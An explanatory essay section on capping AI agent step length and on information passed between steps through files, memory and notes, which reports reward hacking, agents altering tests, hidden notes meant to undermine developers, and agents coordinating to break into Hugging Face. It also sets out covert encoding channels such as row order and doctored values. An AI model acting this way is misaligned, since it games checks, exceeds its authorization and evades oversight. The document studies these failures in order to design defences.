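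Limits on access stop working when the exploit uses something the agent needs. The phone company can delete the record numbers before handing over its data, because a legitimate predictor doesn't need them. It can't solve the problem of near-duplicate customers by deleting a column, because no single column reveals the answer and the agent has to see the training data. It also can't hide the tests from an agent whose job is to write code that passes them. In these cases the company needs a better check, such as evaluating the predictor on customers who joined later or running the code on tests that the agent has never seen. Thaman expects that, unless developers keep improving defences like these, they will become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

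## Information carried between steps in files and memory

An exploit that spans several steps depends on what information passes from one step to the next. The model of the length cap represented this as r, the chance that the next step continues an unfinished exploit. Even when every step starts with an empty context, r may not fall close to zero if an agent can write something in one step that an agent in a later step will read.

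To see why, let x_i be the assignment in step i and y_i the work the agent hands in. An agent with a memory m uses what it remembers and then updates it:

(y_i, m_{i+1}) = F(x_i, m_i).

An agent that forgets everything between steps, but can read and write a file s, does this:

(y_i, s_{i+1}) = G(x_i, s_i).

The two formulas have the same form. If the file can hold everything the first agent would remember, and the forgetful agent writes it down and reads it back, the two agents can behave identically. Similarly, a person who cannot form new memories can follow a plan for weeks by keeping a diary.

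Real agents don't always write down what matters or look for it later, so r usually stays below 1. The company can also inspect, change or delete a file before the next step starts, but a cap on the number of actions doesn't do any of this.

Information can also pass between steps without a message. For example, a training agent may use the doctored record numbers without being told where they came from.

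### Where a step can leave information

The phone company's cleaning agent could leave something for the training agent in at least six places.

| Channel | What the cleaning agent could leave there |
|---|---|
| Work products | The cleaned data file, with the new record numbers in it |
| Summaries | A line in the hand-off report recommending the record number as an input |
| Notes | A text file in the project folder with the same recommendation |
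| Memory stores | A "lesson" that the system loads at the start of later jobs |
| Changed settings | A default list of inputs that now includes the record number |
| Shared services | A message on a server that agents in several steps can reach |

A changed setting can take effect without any later agent reading it, and so can a tool that an agent writes in one step and runs in another. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. An agent could write a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Averaged over eight language models, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. These were careless mistakes rather than exploits, but a tool could also carry an exploit from one step to another.

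### One bit can be enough

The company might try to close these channels by shortening its hand-offs. How much that helps depends on how much information the later agent needs.

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an agent has N options, a message of log₂ N bits is enough to pick out any one of them. The training agent either includes the record number or leaves it out, so one bit is enough. A short summary holds far more than that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a summary of only ten tokens can carry up to

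10 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 166 bits.

To carry nothing, the hand-off would have to be empty or identical every time.

The later agent also has to interpret the bit correctly, which is easy if the message is in plain words. Training can teach agents a code, as it did in the loan experiment, where the agent learned to read hints in the tone of its own summaries.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a short note changed an agent's behavior in a later session. A user told an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some test results without checking first, and the agent wrote itself a note that the user didn't want to be asked for confirmation. In a new session, the agent was told to apply settings that would have sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It queried the payment in all ten runs without the note, but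 went ahead in all ten otherwise identical runs with it.

This example is more clear-cut than most, but the effect holds generally for this model. Across 200 scenarios where the agent should have asked the user first, its own notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to about 80%.

A short message is enough when the later agent can already do something and only needs to decide whether to do it. Passing on a password or a long program takes more space. Shorter hand-offs should therefore lower r for exploits that depend on such details, but not for the renumbering trick.

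### A shortcut saved as a useful lesson

Some agent systems save records of past jobs, including how well each one went, and load relevant records when a similar job comes up. If a shortcut happens to work once, the agent can then start using it routinely on similar jobs.

Shao and colleagues tested one such system with 40 invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, an action had earned good feedback, and the agent then received a new request for which that action was wrong. In one medical case, the agent had earned good feedback for reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing, and the new patient had a gunshot wound. The seven models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, gave unsafe answers in an average of 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them.

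Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the test doesn't show whether an agent would save such lessons on its own. A longer simulation suggests that it might. A customer service agent handled 100 requests in a row, and the researchers tested it after every ten. It remained stable until request 50 but did much worse at request 60. Between those two tests, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings. This was a single simulation with one older model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

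Each of these conversations is a short step, and the first bad refund was an exploit that fitted inside one. The memory made the agent repeat it. The memory works like training here, because past rewards shape later behaviour even though the model itself stays the same. Such a memory could even undo the benefit of MONA. If the phone company stores the final result of each job with the notes from every step, the cleaning agent could learn from those records that renumbered files lead to accepted reports, although its training never gave it credit for them.

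A saved lesson can also cause harm even if it was correct when the agent saved it. Liang and colleagues had agents repair small pieces of software in which the code was right and a test was out of date. The agents couldn't change the code, so updating the test was the proper repair. After ten such sessions, an agent's notes typically included a rule to update the test whenever it conflicted with the code. The researchers then used 50 new cases in which the test was right and the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In these cases, the agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem.

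The table gives the share of runs in which the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

| Model | No memory | Full record of earlier sessions | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The exact rates are uncertain because each figure for notes comes from only six notes, reused many times. With notes from 15 sessions instead of ten, for example, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 18%. A safety filter also ended many of Fable 5's sessions early, which lowers its figures.

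Still, all five models did worse with their own short notes than with the full record, which counts against shortening hand-offs as a solution. Liang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose the agent learned to take a certain action in a context c₀. The full memory is the pair (act, c₀), and the shortened one is (act, ·), with the condition missing. An agent that follows the full memory exactly acts only in c₀, while one that follows the shortened memory acts everywhere and is wrong with probability P(x ≠ c₀), where x is the new situation. For example, if three in ten of the failing tests it meets later are correct, it will spoil those tests.

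The same notes also led to more cheating on ImpossibleBench, the coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by only 4 percentage points and Fable 5's by 1. Part of the increase came from more runs finishing within the 300-message limit, because the researchers counted runs that reached the limit as not cheating. Among finished runs, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95%. The notes may have shortened the agents' search for a way to pass, letting them complete more exploits within the limit. If so, memory also makes caps on run length less effective at preventing exploits.

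### A habit that persists

An agent may also repeat an exploit simply because it remembers the last one. In the Wordle test run by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games, and one use of the planted answer file nearly always led to another. Two other models never used the file in this setup.

Memory is the most likely reason the agents' behaviour changed after a first exploit, because the model and the rules stayed the same. The agents always kept their full memory, however, so there is no comparison without it. One later game supports this explanation. In its reasoning, Gemini referred to the file it had decrypted in the previous game and looked into whether the same approach would work again.

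The agent could be carrying over both the file's location and a precedent for using it. A short note about the location would preserve that knowledge but perhaps not the precedent. Wiping the memory would remove both.

Some invented numbers illustrate what wiping an agent's memory might achieve. Suppose an agent without memory finds and uses the file in 10% of its games, or one game in ten on average. An agent with memory makes its first discovery at the same rate but then exploits 95% of the remaining games, so it exploits about four of the ten on average. The chance of at least one exploit in ten games is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, for both agents. A company that wiped the memory between steps would therefore get much less bad work, but wouldn't reduce its chance of getting some.

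### Notes for other agents

Agents sometimes leave notes for other copies of the same model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had in some cases left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. Anthropic included this finding in the model's May 2025 system card, which describes its safety tests. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

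Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and Anthropic attributed the results largely to this version's tendency to obey harmful instructions. Anthropic didn't have results from the same tests for the finished model, but believed that it behaved roughly like other models in use.

The system card also describes how the finished model treated notes that seemed to come from an earlier instance. In a fictional scenario, its instructions said that it had escaped from Anthropic's servers and should continue, and directed it to a file of progress notes. The model read them and carried on without questioning whether it should. Anthropic found that the model rarely started such an escape. An agent may therefore continue a plan that it would not have started, which matters if a new agent handles each step.

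These tests were artificial, but in the spring of 2026 agents at OpenAI began leaving each other notes without being asked to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note on a shared software service asking whether other agents had a file it was missing. The agents were supposed to work separately, but the service turned into a message board. According to OpenAI, such communication usually began when one agent left a note or file "as a form of external memory" and other agents noticed it.

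In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which wiped the board. On 8 July, agents that were stuck on a test of their hacking skills set up a new board. Over the next few days, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to cheat on the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. About ten hours after the message board began, its founder gave a new agent with the same task a file of unfinished research on how to cheat. The new agent then became one of the main organisers.

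A message on the board could change another agent's decision. One agent had stopped short of running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. It went ahead after a second agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reports that the team investigating the attack found several active communication platforms. One of the investigators writes that they had assumed earlier reports of "notes" might refer to routine summaries, or to files that agents happened to come across.

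The incident is strong evidence that separate runs can combine into one long exploit if they share a place to write. It is weaker evidence about short steps in ordinary use, because the agents ran at the same time, used an enormous amount of reasoning and worked without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

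According to the law firm Steptoe, agents in separate test runs at UK AISI left instructions and files in a public code repository, and later agents used them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages, some containing test answers, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

*An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post, describes a much less certain case. It quotes a Reuters report that an agent left notes "apparently for future versions of itself" on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. Sify, a technology site, points out that OpenAI had not confirmed this and that "future versions" might only mean later stages of the same task. Agents often leave notes for later stages for good reasons, but the notes would still pass information between stages that short steps are supposed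 to separate.

### Fresh workspaces and fixed formats

A company can start each step on a new, isolated machine that contains only the files it chooses to pass on. This removes stray notes, changed settings and leftover tools. It doesn't remove anything hidden in the chosen files, and agents can still pass information between steps if their machines share a service they can write to. OpenAI wiped the first message board, but its agents still shared the service and found another way to leave messages there.

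Wiping files also doesn't undo what a model has learned. Steptoe reports that the model behind the second board had trained while the first existed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. OpenAI has since begun isolating such workloads more strictly.

A fixed format limits what an agent can put into a hand-off. If the phone company accepts only a table with certain columns, the cleaning agent can't add a recommendation. In the loan experiment, a numbers-only form would have left no room for hints in the tone. But the permitted values can still carry information. The renumbering trick sends one bit per customer, odd or even, so a file of 10,000 customers carries 10,000 bits. Even the order of 1,000 rows can carry about 8,500 bits, because there are 1,000! possible orders. An ordinary program can close both channels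 by restoring the original record numbers and sorting the rows, but the company has to think of each channel before it can close it.

Liang and colleagues suggest that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, so that a later agent knows when the note applies. This should help with lessons that no longer state their conditions, but the researchers haven't tested it, and their other results suggest that it won't be enough. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes about permissions than most of the Claude models did, yet those notes still made it take more unsafe actions.

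### Recomputing results and reviewing memory

The company can recompute an earlier step's results instead of trusting them. This would expose an invented accuracy figure, and comparing the cleaned file with the raw one would expose the new record numbers. Catching the new record numbers requires going back to the raw file, because repeating only the evaluation on the cleaned file will give the same near-perfect accuracy as before. Recomputing also works poorly for results that depend on judgement, such as which of two conflicting customer records to keep, because two honest agents may disagree.

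The agent shouldn't decide for itself whether to recompute a figure. In another of Liang and colleagues' tests, an optional check, such as recalculating a figure from the raw records, was the only way to discover a serious problem. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 almost never skipped this check and went ahead. When it had notes from jobs where a user had told it not to ask for confirmation, it did so in 66% of the coding scenarios. The user had waived only confirmation for a minor chore, not the check.

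A person or another model can review an agent's notes before a later step uses them. This can catch an openly stated plan or a plainly bad rule, but it is much less reliable with notes that look harmless. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how much each note permitted. Even notes rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) finds that goals can pass to later agents through memory or files, and that reviewing or removing the memory reduces this but does not eliminate it.

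Telling agents to be sceptical of their memories has a similar partial effect. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories only as references and decide independently, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Testing what a note does would be better than judging it by its wording. The company could run a step several times with the note and several times without it, as Liang and colleagues did, and see whether the agent's choices change for no good reason. This would give a rough measure of r for that channel, but it would miss a note that only matters in a situation the company didn't test.

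Someone also has to act on what a review finds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had already noticed message board activity in late May, but the people in charge of the response in July didn't know how significant it was. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

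### What a later step has to know

No company can remove all the information carried between steps of a long task. The agent that trains a model needs the cleaned data, and the agent that writes the report needs the results. Even a system that gives each agent a single elementary operation has to tell it where the work stands. If a later step depends on what an earlier one did, that information has to reach it through some channel, and an agent can misuse that channel. Only jobs that don't depend on each other can avoid this, and those are really separate tasks.

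The company can still choose what it carries over between steps. If an ordinary program restores the original record numbers, the list of inputs is fixed, and the training agent starts on a new machine with only the cleaned file, the renumbering trick no longer works. But when the cleaning agent fills in missing ages, as its job requires, it could enter 40 for customers who cancelled and 41 for those who stayed. The format allows both values, and neither would look odd to a reviewer.

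To prevent this, the company could hide the cancellation column from the agent that fills in the ages and have a different agent fill any gaps in that column. The first agent would then have no cancellation data to encode. The company can't hide the column from the training agent, because the column holds the outcomes that the predictor has to learn.

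## How short a step should be and what that costs

The training agent needs the cancellation column, so the phone company can't close every channel, and someone has to notice exploits in the work itself. How long a step can be then depends on how much work that person can judge.

Farquhar and colleagues set two upper limits on the size of a step. The judgement limit is the largest piece of work that an overseer can evaluate accurately. The harm limit keeps a step safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. Lindner gave Filan a similar rule, that a step should be the longest one in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Steps shouldn't be shorter than that without a reason, because an agent with more room can find better strategies.

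### When no length works

The work also sets a lower limit, because a step has to produce something that an overseer can judge on its own merits. Suppose this takes at least w actions, the overseer can judge at most J actions, and the agent could do unacceptable harm in D actions. The length L of a step then has to satisfy

w ≤ L ≤ J and L < D.

With the invented numbers below, the phone company can't find such a length for any of its jobs.

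| Job | Smallest useful piece (w) | Most the specialist can judge (J) | Fewest actions to serious harm (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Train the predictor | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Write the report | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the agents have broad access. A single action can delete the only copy of the customer file or upload it to a public website, so shortening the steps doesn't help. Having the agents work on copies without an internet connection raises D far above any step length the company would consider. Cleaning and reporting then fit within the limits.

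Training the predictor still doesn't fit in a ten-action step. The agent tries some settings, looks at the errors and tries others, and by the end it may have only a half-finished predictor that nobody can evaluate. The company could measure the predictor's accuracy, but using that result as an approval reward when training the agent would bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Otherwise the company has to make longer steps easier to judge, or accept weaker oversight.

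To find these limits, Lindner recommends working out what harm a model could do in a given time and testing how well the overseers judge steps of different lengths. The company could plant exploits in 20 records of past work at each length and see how many the specialist catches. If the specialist catches 19 when the records are 20 actions long but only 12 when they are 40 actions long, the shorter length is the better choice. Even with 19 out of 20 caught, the true detection rate could still be only 75%, and the test covers only the kinds of exploit that someone thought to plant.

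Shortening steps can't prevent some kinds of harm. Filan pointed out that an agent can quickly mislead an overseer by saying what the overseer wants to hear. Farquhar and colleagues expect that weak agents can safely take long steps, but that the longest safe step for strongly superhuman agents may be short and hard to identify.

### Why a cap in minutes loosens

Software can easily cap the minutes or tokens a step uses. But a better model gets more done within the same cap, so the cap becomes less restrictive as models improve.

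METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert would take, not by how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

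A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's earlier set of tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave new estimates in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length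 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimated horizon were 40 hours, the true one could then be 17 hours or 92.

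Suppose an agent works s times as fast as a person and each step lasts b minutes. In one step, the agent can do about s × b minutes of human work, if the model is capable of work that long. With a 30-minute cap and s = 4, that is two hours. A model with a 20-minute horizon would rarely manage two hours' worth of work, so its own ability would limit it more than the cap would. A model with a 40-hour horizon could use the full two hours, and if it worked twice as fast, it could do four hours of human work in the same 30 minutes.

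A cap on step length could fail quickly if it relies on a model's weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Faster computers don't change how much work an agent can do under a cap on actions, but better models can do more because they need fewer actions for the same work. In *CLASHarness*, a limit of 20 actions stopped Gemini 3.5 Flash in most rounds and Claude Opus 5 in almost none. The company should retest its caps whenever it changes the model, whatever unit it uses.

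### When tiny steps succeed

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* shows that legitimate work can still be completed when it is split into very small steps. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned a single move and the new position.

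The system, called MAKER, asked for repeated answers to each move until one answer was three votes ahead. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The chance that the vote picks the right one is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. If agents get one move in a thousand wrong, a run without voting will almost certainly fail. A lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The actual run used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made no mistakes.

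Voting works only if the agents' errors are largely independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. The system also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs of confusion. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The task suited this method unusually well. Every agent's instructions included the strategy, the next agent needed only a short description of the disks besides that, and each move had one right answer, so votes could be compared by exact match. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* distinguishes insight (coming up with a plan) from execution, and tests only execution. The phone company's training step needs both, and two good agents might build different predictors.

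METR's long tasks are also less suited to short steps. A typical one is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier fixes. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could easily divide them up.

The paper also argues that tiny steps improve safety, because an agent with a narrow job and a limited view is easier to isolate and audit, and running several agents independently on each step makes it harder for them to collude. But voting favours whatever most agents do. Suppose all exploits lead to one answer and all honest work leads to another. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, voting would cut an exploit rate of 12% to about 0.25%, but would raise a rate of 76% to about 97%. Voting wouldn't detect o3's exploit in the log task, because the copied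 list was identical to the honest answer.

### When more structure hurts

A harness is the software and instructions that structure an agent's work. In their study of harnesses, Wang and colleagues had one model write plans of one to ten steps for each of 32 command-line tasks. A second model, GLM-5, then attempted each task once with each plan. The pass rate rose with the number of steps up to six, then fell.

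This isn't a direct test of step caps, because the plans were only lists in the agent's instructions and nothing stopped the agent at the end of a step. The agent tried each task only once per plan, so one success or failure changes the pass rate by about three percentage points, and six may not be the true optimum.

The same study found that planning only the first few steps can work better than planning all of them. In one task, the agent had to schedule groups of requests to a language model. When given a full ten-step plan, it kept revising its intermediate decisions and never finished. It completed the task when given only the first three steps, which were to read the inputs, find feasible sizes and choose shared shapes, and left to work out the rest.

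This is only one real task, but simulations showed the same pattern. Simulated agents had to reach a total of 100 by adding random amounts, hitting set subtotals along the way. An agent that adds between 6 and 14 at a time will usually overshoot a subtotal of 5, even if it could have reached 100 without the subtotals. Requiring another stage helps only if it reduces the risk of failing the rest of the task by more than the risk it adds.

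Suppose, for example, that an agent completes each prescribed stage 95% of the time. If it has a 50% chance of finishing the task with no plan, an 80% chance of finishing the remainder after two prescribed stages, and an 86% chance after four, its overall chances are:

- with no plan, 50%
- with two stages, 0.95² × 0.80 ≈ 72%
- with four stages, 0.95⁴ × 0.86 ≈ 70%.

In the simulations, stronger agents did best with fewer prescribed stages. Anthropic's decision to drop its sprints after moving to a stronger model fits this pattern. This is a problem for the safety argument, because companies will have more reason to remove short steps as their agents become more capable of elaborate exploits. A plan for only the first few steps also leaves the agent without guidance near the end of the task, where many of the checks are. Wang and colleagues didn't measure exploits, so their results show that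 extra structure can reduce success, but not whether the protection is worth it.

### Whether short-horizon systems are enough

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power. Carlsmith also considers whether people need to train AI systems to pursue long-term goals to get useful research from them. He thinks much of the research on making AI safe doesn't require this. A system can look for bugs, run short experiments or write papers while people supervise it over fairly short periods.

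Carlsmith also argues that short-horizon systems can help with long projects that people couldn't manage alone. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but don't know how. An AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the immediate reward you give for each proposal. If you can recognise good steps, its best way to earn reward is to propose steps that actually lead to the billion dollars. The AI then plans far ahead to get your approval for each step, without having a long-term goal of its own.

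The argument depends on people recognising good steps that they couldn't have thought of. Lindner finds this plausible for research, having often read excellent student proposals that Lindner couldn't have come up with. Carlsmith accepts that some important tasks may be too hard even to check. Developers may also fail to limit a system to short-term goals, or someone may easily turn a short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term one. Systems with long-term goals may also perform better, and Carlsmith thinks people may well train them anyway.

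Newsroom America reports that in METR's November results, staff there judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the first case, people could still judge the AI's proposals, as Carlsmith's argument requires. The second result suggests that having another model approve each step would be risky in work where quality is hard to define.

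The case for short-horizon work is therefore strongest where an expert can explain why a proposed step is good. It is weaker for work like debugging, where a sensible step can depend on hours of earlier discoveries that the expert also has to follow.

### Good strategies that overseers miss

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA also stops agents from learning good strategies that overseers don't understand. Their example comes from the 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the overseer wouldn't see its value in advance.

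Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that this was a good example, because Lee took the move seriously and the commentators seemed to understand it once they saw it. Filan thought some of AI's new opening moves were better examples, because people saw their point only after looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner replied that MONA would miss some exceptional moves but could still produce a significantly superhuman player, especially if a team of experts debated each move. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval of its moves and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

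With MONA, the phone company could also end up with less accurate predictors. If customers who leave optional fields blank are more likely to cancel, a cleaning agent trained with ordinary RL might learn to leave the gaps alone because the predictors then do better. A specialist who considers gaps untidy would approve of filling them, so a MONA agent would learn to remove useful information. This specialist can't easily tell the good strategy from the renumbering trick, since both are odd choices that raise the measured accuracy.

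Because current systems can do only limited harm, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training them with MONA. They advise improving monitoring first, unless a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### A cap for the phone company

Suppose the phone company uses a finished agent and doesn't train it on the results. In trial runs, honest cleaning took 8 to 15 actions and honest training took 25 to 35. The specialist reliably caught planted exploits in cleaning records of up to 20 actions. The company could then choose these limits:

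| Step | Length | Tools and access | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | 20 actions | Can edit a copy, but not the record numbers | Customer data without the cancellation column |
| Train the predictor | 40 actions | New machine, fixed list of inputs | Cleaned data with the cancellation column restored |
| Evaluate it | No agent | An ordinary program | Recent customers whose data no agent has seen |
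| Write the report | 5 actions | Can edit text, but not the accuracy figure | Evaluation results |

No agent has internet access or can change the original data, which satisfies the harm limit. The cap on cleaning is long enough for the slowest honest run and short enough for the specialist to judge the result. An ordinary program restores the cancellation column after the cleaning.

The training step is too long for the specialist to follow. Splitting it would leave half-finished predictors that nobody could judge, so the company relies on access limits and on testing the finished predictor with new customers. A predictor that depended on doctored record numbers would fail that test.

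The report needs only a few actions, and a program inserts the accuracy figure so that the agent can't turn 80% into 93%. The company should stop rejecting every report below 90%, since a predictor built without cheating can't reach that. A manager can instead decide whether 80% is good enough.

An agent that reaches its cap should be able to stop and ask for more actions without penalty. A similar option sharply reduced exploits by GPT-5 and o3 in the contradictory coding tasks. When the company changes its model, it should repeat the trials. If honest cleaning then takes only six actions, a cap of 20 leaves far more spare actions than before, and the company could cut the cap to ten.

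These limits also block some useful changes. If the training agent finds that blank fields predict cancellations, it can't add them to the fixed list of inputs. It can suggest the change in its notes, and the specialist can decide whether to allow it in the next job.
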